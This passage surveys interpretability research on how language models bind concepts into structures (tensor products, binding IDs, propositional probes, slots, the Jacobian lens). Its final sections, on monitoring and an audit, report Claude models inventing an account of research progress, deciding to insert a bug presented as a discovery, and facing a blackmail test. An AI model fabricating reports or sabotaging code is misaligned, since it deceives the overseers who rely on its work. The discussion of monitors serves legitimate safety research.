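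McCoy and colleagues then tested the formula on GPT-OSS-20B as it worked on arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and three grammatical tasks. They used the formula to replace the states for the variable part of the input at every layer. With roles designed for each task, the formula outperformed the bag on all six tasks, and accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own. They could also change the order by editing the vectors. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. In 98% of such trials, the model answered as if the adjective had moved. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was about 90%.

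The structure may be only approximate. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences of varied form from the model's state at the full stop. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, this network reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real states and 96% from the formula's versions of those states. They conclude that the model's states have a noisy form of the structure and that the formula removes the noise. Their view falls between that of Fodor and Pylyshyn and that of people who think neural networks make symbols unnecessary. However, the formula's input is the correct list of words and positions, so the formula can also restore information that a state has lost.

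### Fixed templates and hand-specified roles

Zhang and McCoy used fixed templates to know what information to expect in each state. But in a sequence of exactly six tokens, the third token is always the fourth from the end, so their experiment can't show whether a network counts from the left, from the right or from both ends, although the 2018 results suggest that the difference matters. Similarly, the subject is always the second word in sentences with the same template as "the actor will see the chef", so these sentences can't show whether a network encodes the word's role or its position.

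McCoy and colleagues varied the sentence structure to separate grammar from word position. At the full stop, roles based on position fitted better than roles based on syntax, so a role that looks like "subject" in a fixed template may be "second word". But on two grammatical tasks in GPT-OSS, edits based on sentence structure worked well, while edits based only on word order had low accuracy. A model may therefore use different roles at different tokens or for different tasks.

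Choosing the roles by hand also makes a failure hard to interpret. In the 2018 study, none of the sets of roles tested fitted a network that read the digits in both directions. The network might have used a set that nobody tried, or it might not have used a tensor product at all. For a concept like deception, there is no agreed list of roles.

### Analogies, probes and autoencoders from one formula

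Zhang and McCoy also show that several common methods should work if a state has tensor product structure. Changing 2, 1, 7 to 2, 5, 7 leaves the other terms in the sum unchanged. The difference between the two states is therefore W applied to (f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂, where f₅ and f₁ are filler vectors, r₂ is the vector for the second position, and ⊗ is the tensor product. Changing 3, 1, 0 to 3, 5, 0 gives the same difference. It follows that

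state(2, 1, 7) − state(3, 1, 0) + state(3, 5, 0) ≈ state(2, 5, 7)

In the recurrent networks, the state nearest to the left-hand side was the right one in 99.2% of such analogies.

A linear probe for the second position can undo W, unbind that position and compare the result with each filler vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one set of weights that needs no further training. For the subject in Qwen3-8B, a probe built this way was 99.7% accurate, compared with 99.9% for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, an embedding model, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%. The probes for different positions use the same filler vectors, which suggests that the positions share a code for the items.

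In the GRU that reversed sequences, both kinds of probe had low accuracy on the first token (57% and 59%), even though the network made no errors. This may be because the decoder outputs this token last, after updating its state several times, while a probe has to decode it from the original state.

Zhang and McCoy built sparse autoencoders with one latent for each pairing of a word and a role. Each latent's encoder vector unbinds the role and measures how closely the result matches the word. These autoencoders explained between 92% and 99% of the variance in the sentence states. Zhang and McCoy also tested the formula with activation patching, which copies a state from one prompt into the model's processing of another. Patching with differences computed from the formula had almost the same effects as patching with real states, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models.

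### Treating "7 in third position" as a concept

The earlier defence of enlarging the list of concepts also applies to digits. If "7 in third position" counts as one concept, twenty tokens in six positions give 120 concepts. The state for a sequence is then the sum of six concept vectors, one for each position, so this enlarged bag preserves the order.

It also explains why the methods that Zhang and McCoy derived work. Replacing "1 in second position" with "5 in second position" changes the state by the same vector in every sequence, so analogies work. If the 120 vectors are distinct enough, probes can detect them and an autoencoder can give each one a latent. The autoencoders that Zhang and McCoy built for sentences also use an enlarged bag, with one latent for each of 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, or 159 in total.

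A close fit does not rule out the enlarged bag either. With 20 filler vectors and six role vectors of 64 numbers each, the 120 grids can all be linearly independent. The matrix W can then turn each grid into any vector, so the formula could reproduce 120 unrelated vectors exactly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can arrive at such degenerate solutions. The fit does support the claim that each item contributes a vector that depends on its position and that these vectors are added together.

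The enlarged bag loses the relations among its concepts. It doesn't represent "7 in third position" as more similar to "7 in second position" than to "4 in second position". Someone who knew 119 of the vectors would have no way to work out the last one. With a tensor product, they could work out the vector for "7 in third position" from 7 in other positions and other tokens in third position, because a shared rule builds all 120 combinations from 20 token vectors and 6 position vectors. The 120 concepts are not statistically independent either, because having 7 in third position rules out the other 19 tokens there.

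The two accounts therefore make different predictions about combinations of token and position that the formula has not seen. Zhang and McCoy withheld one token at each position, such as 7 in second position, when fitting the formula, although the networks had trained on every combination. They tested the formula on 5,000 sequences that each contained at least one withheld combination. Accuracy averaged 94%, ranging from 82% for the GRU that copied sequences to 100% for both plain recurrent networks.

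That result has another possible explanation. If the sequences were otherwise random, about 88% of them contained only one withheld combination. Even if the formula conveyed which tokens were present but not where the unfamiliar one belonged, the decoder could put that token in the only empty position. McCoy and colleagues therefore compare their results with 1/n!, the chance of placing n leftover items correctly, which is 100% for one item, 50% for two and about 17% for three. With larger numbers of withheld combinations, the formula did better than this for almost every model, including seven language models at the full stop. The exceptions were a transformer that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

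McCoy and colleagues also tested the method on artificial models whose structure they knew. It generalized to new combinations only when the model bound roles and fillers systematically. Together these tests are good evidence that a bag of unrelated combinations is not the full explanation. They don't rule out separate vectors for some combinations, such as very common ones, and McCoy and colleagues say that models may have both these vectors and systematic binding.

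### Echo features

If a model uses matrix binding, a search for features may find the same concept more than once. In the earlier example, a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous position's state, so each new state has the form x + Ay. If x and y are both sparse sums of the same m concept vectors, the new state looks like a sparse sum of 2m vectors, v₁ to vₘ and Av₁ to Avₘ. A perfect sparse autoencoder would therefore list every concept twice. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A list of six items could produce six versions of each concept.

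Tensor products could produce even more. If the fillers and the roles are both sums of m possible features, there are m² possible pairs, and many would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which might be too rare even though "inspiring" and "architecture" are both common enough to find.

Wattenberg and Viégas also point to an existing dictionary with one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. These could be echoes, but a model could also have two such features without any matrix connecting them. They suggest looking for a single linear transformation that maps many features onto their supposed echoes. The transformation has to work on pairs that the researcher did not use to find it, because in a space of 256 dimensions, some matrix will map any 20 linearly independent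 vectors onto any other 20 vectors, whether or not they represent the same concepts.

The built probes give some evidence for the relation that echoes require, because they read different positions using the same filler vectors. Zhang and McCoy's trained autoencoders are less informative. Each latent was scored by how often it was more active on a sentence with a given word in a given role than on a sentence without that word in that role. A latent that responded equally to "actor" anywhere would score about 99% as a detector of "actor as subject", because "actor" is the object in only one sentence in 77. High scores therefore don't show that the autoencoder learned separate latents for subject and object.

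### Different directions for reading and steering

Echoes could also explain why the best vector for reading a concept may differ from the best one for steering. In Wattenberg and Viégas's toxicity example, a probe might use only Av, the echo of the toxicity vector v from the previous token. But if later layers depend more on the current token, subtracting Av will do little to make the output less toxic. The best intervention might subtract c₁v + c₂Av, and the researcher would have to find the two weights by experiment.

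The same gap can arise without echoes. In the earlier example of red and round, the model added red as [1.0, 0.0] but read it with [1.0, −0.75], a vector that cancels the interference from round. Adding this reading vector to a state would lower the state's second number, which the presence of red never changes.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions that connects these two vectors. Each direction is proportional to

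(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how states vary among texts with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number. When λ is large, the direction is close to the difference of means. As λ gets smaller, the direction gives less weight to variation unrelated to the label. If the presence of round is the only such variation, the direction for red goes from [1.0, 0.0] at large λ towards a multiple of [1.0, −0.75] as λ approaches zero.

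Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They set the steering strength so that every direction changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the difference of means or closer to it than the best direction for probing was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had an effect 27 to 56% stronger than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched.

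These results confirm that the gap is common for the two concepts, but they do not test whether echoes cause it. Echoes would add to the variation that Σ measures, but so would any other overlapping concept. To test the explanation, a researcher would need to identify v and Av separately and change how much each affects the output.

Some steering failures have other causes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes concepts that are present in a state but whose difference of means doesn't align with the model's output weights, so adding that difference has little effect on the answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a vector built to make correct answers more likely in Gemma-3-4B instead raised the probability of whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. The main problem in this case is that the name "correctness" doesn't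 describe the vector's effect.

### Testing a direction in several roles

Suppose a researcher extracts a direction for deception from texts in which the model always deceives the user. The direction may represent deception in general or only deception by the model. To find out, the researcher can compute a separate difference of means for texts in which the user deceives the model, keeping the vocabulary as similar as possible. If the dot product of the two directions is near zero, the first should be named "deception by the model". If it is clearly positive, the directions share a component, but that component could include other concepts common to both sets of texts.

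Combining the roles in one set of examples doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a token adds an orthogonal unit vector, a different one at each of six positions. The average of the six vectors has a cosine of only 0.41 with each. A probe along this average would give the same weak reading wherever the token appeared, so it could help detect the token but not locate it.

For steering, the difference of means at the position where the researcher will add the vector is a reasonable starting point. A probe's accuracy is not enough reason to use its direction instead. The researcher should also test the steering on pairs of texts that contain the same items in different roles. If adding the vector for "deception by the model" changes the output just as much when the user is deceiving, there is no evidence from the test that the model uses the role.

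## How models keep track of which person has which attribute

The recurrent networks in the digit experiments had to fit a whole sequence into one vector. A transformer keeps a separate state for every token, so it can divide the information among positions. If the two countries in the text "Alice lives in Italy. Bob lives in France." are swapped, the list of active concepts stays the same, so the list isn't enough to determine where Bob lives. Facts learned in training don't help, since the pairing exists only in this text, so the model must store the pairing somewhere in its states.

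### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the two members of each pair. Let e₁ and e₂ be the tags for names, and c₁ and c₂ the tags for countries. The two versions of the text then produce these states, where each word stands for its concept vector:

| Token | Alice in Italy, Bob in France | Alice in France, Bob in Italy |
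|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + e₁ | Alice + e₁ |
| Alice's country | Italy + c₁ | France + c₁ |
| Bob | Bob + e₂ | Bob + e₂ |
| Bob's country | France + c₂ | Italy + c₂ |

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches Bob's. The tags e₂ and c₂ can be different vectors, as long as the model matches them to each other.

The sum of the four states is the same in every column. Pooling the states into one list would lose the pairing even if the list included the tags, because the columns differ only in which tag shares a position with which country. This scheme needs only addition, unlike a tensor product, because the positions already keep the pairs separate.

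Feng and Steinhardt tested this account mainly on LLaMA-30B. Their texts placed two people in the capitals of two countries, and the model had to name each person's city. In one experiment, they replaced the state at a country's token with the state from another text and held the states at later tokens fixed. The model then named the new country's capital for the person paired with the original country and gave its usual answer for the other person. In a second experiment, they altered the position information so that the model processed the two names as if they had swapped places. The answers barely changed, so the model was not pairing names with countries by their positions in the text.

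In their most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt swapped only the tags. They averaged over 500 texts, which cancels the particular names and countries and leaves the differences e₂ − e₁ and c₂ − c₁. Adding one of these differences to the first person's state and subtracting it from the second person's swaps their tags. Swapping the country tags reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model gave each person the other's city. Swapping the name tags had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead made almost no difference.

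The double exchange changed every tag in the text but none of the answers, whereas changing every country would have changed every answer. A tag affects the output only by matching another tag, much as the number on a cloakroom ticket matters only because it matches the number on the coat. A tag therefore has no meaning as a concept. The vector c₁ carries no information about Alice or Italy, and the best name for it might be "belongs to the first pair", which describes the text rather than the world.

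The tags also work outside the task they come from. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags from capital-city texts with three people and inserted tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and only 47% with tags from short biographies, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals task itself and 33% for chance. Weighted sums of tags also worked as new tags, provided they were far enough apart for the model to distinguish them. A learned dictionary therefore can't have a separate entry for every tag.

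Models don't rely on such tags alone. Feng and Steinhardt found a different mechanism, which they call direct binding, in a question-answering task. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh et al. (2026) studied nine models on ten tasks and found that retrieval by a pair's position in a list works well at the beginning and end but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models also retrieve an answer through the word it is paired with, or through a pointer to the answer itself. A causal model that combined these three mechanisms predicted the models' next-token distributions with 95% agreement.

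### Recovering whole statements

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used matching to recover statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text stated the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, making six statements to recover.

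Propositional probes first read the concepts separately. Each name, country, occupation and food has a vector, which is the average of the states for that item minus the average for its category. At each token, the probe for a category picks the item whose vector has the highest dot product with the token's state, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold. This step produces a bag with two names, two countries, two occupations and two foods.

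To find the tag directions needed to match the items, the researchers took a text with two name-country pairs and moved the tags to their midpoints, so that the model chose between the two countries at chance. They then added a vector x to one name and subtracted it from the other, and did the same to the countries with a vector y. If x and y work as matching tags, the probability of the right answer rises above 0.5. The second derivative of this probability with respect to x and y is a matrix that shows which directions match. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace.

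The probe then projects the states into this subspace and computes a weighted dot product for each pair of name and attribute. It assigns each attribute to the name with the highest score. If "Italy" scores higher with "Carol" than with "Samuel", the output is LivesIn(Carol, Italy). The probe chooses the relation "lives in" because Italy is a country, without reading the relation itself. This works only because each category has just one relation.

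Feng and colleagues trained the probes on texts built from simple templates. They tested the probes on new template texts, on versions rewritten as short stories, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they also prompted the model with questions about each person. The table gives the share of texts with all six statements right, with the overlap in brackets. The overlap is the number of correct statements in the output divided by the number of statements that appear in either the output or the correct list. If the output assigns one food to the wrong person, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

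| Text | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) |
| Short stories | 55% (0.90) | 93% (0.98) |
| Spanish stories | 26% (0.78) | 40% (0.78) |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% (0.99) | 7% (0.49) |
| Short stories after the same instruction | 55% (0.90) | 4% (0.48) |
| Spanish stories after the same instruction | 24% (0.76) | 6% (0.51) |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 9% (0.68) | 0% (0.00) |

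Most of the method's errors on the stories seem to come from reading concepts rather than matching them. The probes for names, foods, countries and occupations found exactly the right items in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the English stories. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in 68% of stories, not far above the 55% that the whole method achieved. Matching is still essential, because when a random subspace replaced the binding subspace, the overlap on template texts fell to 0.33 and no text was completely right. Giving every attribute to the same person would produce the same score, since three of the six statements would be right.

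In the lower rows of the table, the probes stayed faithful to the text but the model's answers did not. These cases show that a model can keep track of what a text states while answering wrongly about it. An instruction to give the opposite answer is a mild test, because a model needs the right answer to work out its opposite. The probes lost some accuracy in a harder test, which used a model trained to answer Spanish questions wrongly. In another test, the texts stated the gender of people in stereotypically male or female occupations. Both the probes and the model's answers were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, although the probes were much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects how the model binds the words as well as how it answers.

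A monitor built this way could catch a model that misreports its input, but not one that lies about something the input doesn't mention. It may also be less reliable when the text describes more than two people. With three people, the matching scores did not clearly separate the second from the third, although swapping their components in the subspace still swapped their attributes.

### A grid of people and relations

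The relation can't always be inferred from the category. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm," both attributes are cities and both belong to Sean, so a tag for Sean would not show which is his birthplace. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes that the state at each attribute contains two coordinates, one for the person and one for the relation, each numbered in order of mention. If the text goes on to say that Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin, Berlin would be in the cell for person 2 and relation 2.

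The coordinates were found by applying partial least squares to the states at attribute tokens in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This regression method looks for a few directions that vary together with the numbers it predicts. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and a plot of the two main directions showed a grid. The grid adds little evidence beyond the fit, since the method was looking for directions that track two sets of whole numbers. But the fit suggests that people are arranged in order along a line, which a mechanism based on matching tags would not require.

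Dai and colleagues checked the pattern in five domains, with several templates and paraphrases for each. They could read the coordinates in all five domains and both models, most clearly in layers 10 to 20. Adding a fixed vector could shift one domain's grid onto another's. A researcher who used one domain's grid in another without this shift could read the wrong cell.

They tested whether the models use the grid with questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The example conveys the relation without repeating the text's wording, so the model can't answer by copying a matching phrase. They moved the state at "Berlin" to 10,000 points across the grid and recorded the model's score for Berlin as the answer. The score was highest in Berlin's cell and fell smoothly with distance from its centre. In another experiment, they moved the example's state one step along the relation axis,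 and the score for the original answer fell while the score for the answer under the next relation rose.

Disturbing the states along the grid's directions also lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. This is weak evidence for the grid, because disturbing almost any direction the model uses would lower accuracy more than disturbing a random one. Moving the states to chosen cells is a stronger test, since the grid can be used to predict which answer the model should then give.

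The study criticizes earlier work, including the binding-ID experiments, for using very short texts and treating binding as one-dimensional, but its grid extends the tags more than it contradicts them. The person coordinate serves the same purpose as a tag, and the relation coordinate adds information that had to be inferred from the category when using propositional probes. The relation coordinate isn't a concept either, because it records only the relation's place in the order of the text. The coordinate for the second relation could mean where someone lives in one text and where someone works in another.

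### Information about two people at one position

The tags and the grid each link an attribute to one person. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single state can also hold another person's attribute. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 texts describing eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. Their probe contained four classifiers that could each use different directions for the same traits. For each character, another component learned which classifiers to use at a given position.

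At the end of a sentence, the probe could read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. Traits of earlier characters were harder to read, except for the first character's. Separate classifiers specialized in the current and previous characters, whose traits the model represents in two different formats that Bogdan and Lindsey call slots. The classifiers' weights were nearly uncorrelated (0.11), so a direction for "the current character is brave" would largely fail to detect that the previous character is brave.

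The slot for the previous character resembles the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted, because it repeats information from earlier text along new directions. However, it is not simply a rotated copy of the current character's slot, since a rotation would preserve how similar the traits are to one another, and those similarities had a correlation of only 0.34 between the two slots. The same current and previous slots appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters, and no slot consistently represented what the user had said.

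Bogdan and Lindsey then tested when the model uses this information. Suppose Alice is tall and Bob, who comes next, is cool. Changing the record of Alice at Bob's tokens altered the answer to "Who came after Alice?" Steering that record towards a trait opposite to Bob's made the model more likely to report a conflict between neighbours. But changing Bob's tokens had almost no effect on the model's answers about whether any character was tall or who the tall character was. For those questions, the model used Alice's own tokens, even though a probe could have read the answer from Bob's.

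This limit affects sentences that attach two people to one word. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", then asked for a particular person's food or drink. The bags at "food" and "drinks" would both contain Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming, so a model with only those two bags would have to guess. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and several much larger open models often failed. A model could reach 75% by storing one correct pairing for each object and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person has a separate token after the object. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the original version, so the limit doesn't apply to every transformer.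 The experiment doesn't show how those two models avoid it.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for recovering more than concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, a system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Adding negation to the list of active concepts would separate these two, but the list would still not show what the negation applies to. For example, "Delete the files and don't alert the users" contains the same concepts as "Alert the users and don't delete the files".

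Chalmers argues that researchers also need to identify a system's propositional attitudes, meaning the attitudes it takes to the propositions it represents. A system that represents a war might believe that one has begun, have one as a goal, or suppose one in order to reason about its consequences. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a record of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. He cites the propositional probes as existing work in this area, but an output such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy) does not show whether the model accepts the statement or only registers that the text contains it.

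Thought logging assumes that a system has definite attitudes to definite propositions, and the best reply to Chalmers is that it may not. Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude terms from everyday psychology. Chalmers accepts that AI may need more precise categories, and he proposes "generalized" attitudes that would cover even a thermostat's target temperature. But new categories would not help if the model stores no single proposition to log. In Qwen3-32B, the state at Bob's tokens contained Alice's trait, but the model used it for only some questions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-70B. When the model read texts about the changing contents of seven boxes, its state at the final token did not encode the contents of all the boxes together.

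A defender of thought logging could answer that beliefs include dispositions, such as a readiness to give the right answer about any box. The log would then depend on which questions the researcher thought to ask. *still no lie detector for llms* argues that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and the slot experiments suggest that the answer may depend on how the model has to use the information. This weakens the case for logging beliefs and desires, but it does not justify logging a list of concepts instead, because "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" mean different things whatever attitude the system has to them.

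### Comparing states at different positions

In the binding-ID account, the state at one token is close to a small bag of concepts, such as Italy plus a tag. The pairing of Alice with Italy is a relation between states at two positions. Earlier work also treated positions separately. For example, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) looked for the contents of each beaker in a text at the tokens that introduced that beaker.

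An extracted direction can accidentally include tags. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for Italy, but in the training texts Italy always belongs to the first person and France to the second. The difference of means is then Italy − France + c₁ − c₂. Adding it to France + c₂, the state for Bob's country, gives Italy + c₁. This replaces France with Italy, but it also replaces Bob's tag with Alice's, so the model may no longer connect Bob with any country. Randomizing the order of the countries across the texts removes c₁ − c₂ from the average.

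A direction for deception can pick up tags in the same way. Even if it doesn't, a high reading at one token doesn't show who is deceiving whom. To find out, the researcher has to compare the state at that token with the states at both people's names, or change one person's state and see whether the model changes its answer about who the deceiver is.

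## Reading a state as a list of words with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, converts a state into a ranked list of words. Unlike propositional probes and the grid of people and relations, it doesn't require a researcher to know in advance which people and attributes to look for, which an auditor with an unfamiliar transcript usually doesn't know. The list has no grammar, so anyone who relies on it alone is treating the state as a bag of concepts.

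### How the lens turns a state into words

Adding a vector to the state at one layer and position shifts the final-layer states at that position and later ones. If the vector is small enough, each shift is approximately a matrix, called the Jacobian, times the vector. Each entry of the Jacobian gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state.

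The Jacobian differs from text to text. In a question about legs, a push towards "spider" may make "eight" more likely, while in other texts it may make "spider" itself more likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobians over starting positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining text. Effects specific to one context mostly wash out, which leaves one matrix J for each layer. The scores for a state h are then

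scores = W · norm(Jh)

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. Sorting the scores gives the list.

For example, let J have the rows [1, 0] and [1, 1], and let W have the rows [1, 0] for "spider" and [0, 1] for "ant". For the state h = [2, −1], Jh is [2, 1]. Without the rescaling, "spider" scores 2 and "ant" scores 1. Multiplying W by J first gives the J-lens vectors, [1, 0] for "spider" and [1, 1] for "ant", and their dot products with the state are again 2 and 1. The logit lens leaves out J, so it scores "ant" at −1.

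In the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. In the last few, they switch to the token the model is about to output. The useful lists come from the layers in between. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lists from the middle layers show "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### Choosing one sum among many

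Many tokens have similar directions, so ranking them by dot product tends to produce a redundant list. If a state contains "soccer", interference can also give "football" a high score. To reduce this redundancy, Gurnee and colleagues look for a short weighted sum of J-lens vectors that comes close to the state. A vocabulary has more tokens than a state has dimensions, so the vectors are overcomplete, meaning that many different sums can give the same state.

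Suppose the vectors are [1, 0] for "spider", [0, 1] for "legs" and [−1, −1] for "France", and the state is [2, 1]. Three of the sums that give this state are

- 2 spider + 1 legs
- 3 spider + 2 legs + 1 France
- 1 spider − 1 France

Allowing at most two words rules out the middle sum, and requiring nonnegative weights rules out the last, which has a negative weight on "France". Only "2 spider + 1 legs" satisfies both conditions, but the conditions don't always leave a single answer. If the vector for "France" were [1, 1], the state would also equal "1 spider + 1 France". The search algorithm builds one sum in steps, so it returns one list even when another would fit equally well.

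The J-space is the set of states that are sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. It is not a subspace, because adding two states that use 25 vectors each can give a state that needs 50. Any state the model produces can be split into its J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues chose 25 words because, in a typical middle-layer state, adding more improves the fit no more than adding random directions does. The 25 words explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. The list therefore falls far short of the bag-of-concepts assumption's most basic claim, that the concepts leave little of the state unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-space as a small, privileged part of a larger sum. Sparse autoencoder directions outside the J-space mostly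 represent syntax and bookkeeping.

The 25 words are also not independent concepts. After the model had read only the word "shark", the list contained "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". When the model read 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items, including words it had not yet reached. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had already read were present at any one time. "Whale" in a readout may therefore be part of how the model represents sea animals in general.

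### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the concepts on the list affect the model's computation by swapping one concept for another partway through. They calculated how much of each concept's J-lens vector the state contained, correcting for overlap between the two vectors as the reading vectors did for red and round. They then exchanged the two amounts and left the part of the state orthogonal to both vectors unchanged.

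Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the answer that fit the new word became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This is evidence against a simpler explanation for the swap's success, that the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", because both swaps would then work at the same layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, considers a similar explanation. A model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city", without representing France. The reviewer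 finds this unlikely for Claude because the intermediate swap takes effect earlier. But in the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer were about equally effective on some prompts.

The model can use the same word in its state to answer different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 such swaps, using countries, months, animals and numbers. The right new answer ranked first in 76 swaps, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst, and most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the state. Number words may have done poorly because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them along directions that don't match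 the number tokens.

Although the J-space component is small, it has most of the effect on the model's answers in these tests. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues extracted the intermediate concept without the lens, by subtracting average states, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they also stopped the model from restoring the concept to the J-space in later layers.

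In the prompt about champagne or spiders, the lens finds one intermediate step. In longer calculations, the order of the steps can be visible across layers, even though no single list shows it. As Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reached the top of the list first, then "42", then "49".

### Words that are listed but not used

A word can be on the list without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, although "Spanish" had appeared on the list about as often as in the first task. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, interprets this as the model having two routes for using the same fact, only one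 of which the swap disrupts.

A model can also keep track of something that doesn't appear in its readouts. To continue text with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how long each line is, but no numbers appeared in the readouts during this task. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters the line had. They appeared even more often when it was asked what letter that number starts with, which requires using the count in a further step.

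Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space matters for flexible reasoning but not for practised, automatic processing. To test this more broadly, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them over the widest band reduced accuracy almost to zero on the questions with an intermediate step, but barely affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a passage. Sonnet 4.5 with the vectors removed did much worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and writing sonnets. It kept much more of its accuracy on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

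These results limit what we can conclude when a word is missing from the list. If a model is practised at deceiving, "deceive" might never appear there. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about misaligned behaviour in general. They also have no way to predict whether a new task will use the J-space.

### An audit, and three meanings of "fake"

In one audit, an automated auditor invited Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results and replied with a made-up account of research progress.

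The reply gives no reason for this, but the J-lens's top words at one position in the search results included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had recognized a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text planted in its input. This case impressed the reviewer, who would not have thought of the explanation without the lens.

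The explanation assumes that "fake" describes the search results, but the word could also describe the research progress that the model was about to invent. The readout was taken inside the results, which favours the first reading. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "fake" appeared as the model decided to insert a bug into a codebase and present it as a discovery. In a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail, "fake" appeared alongside "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized the scenario as artificial. The same word therefore accompanied someone else's deception, the model's own deception and a staged test, and an auditor has to use the surrounding text to tell them apart.

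### "Beyond a bag of concepts"

A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the concepts are present but not how they are bound. The list would be the same for a spider with eight legs and for eight spiders on the legs of a table. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem under the heading "Beyond a bag of concepts". They think it plausible that the model gives its concepts roles, or combines them into relations, in ways that the list can't show, and they call the J-space a useful first approximation. Dawlah and colleagues later tested whether the list reflects who is the agent and who is the patient of an action.

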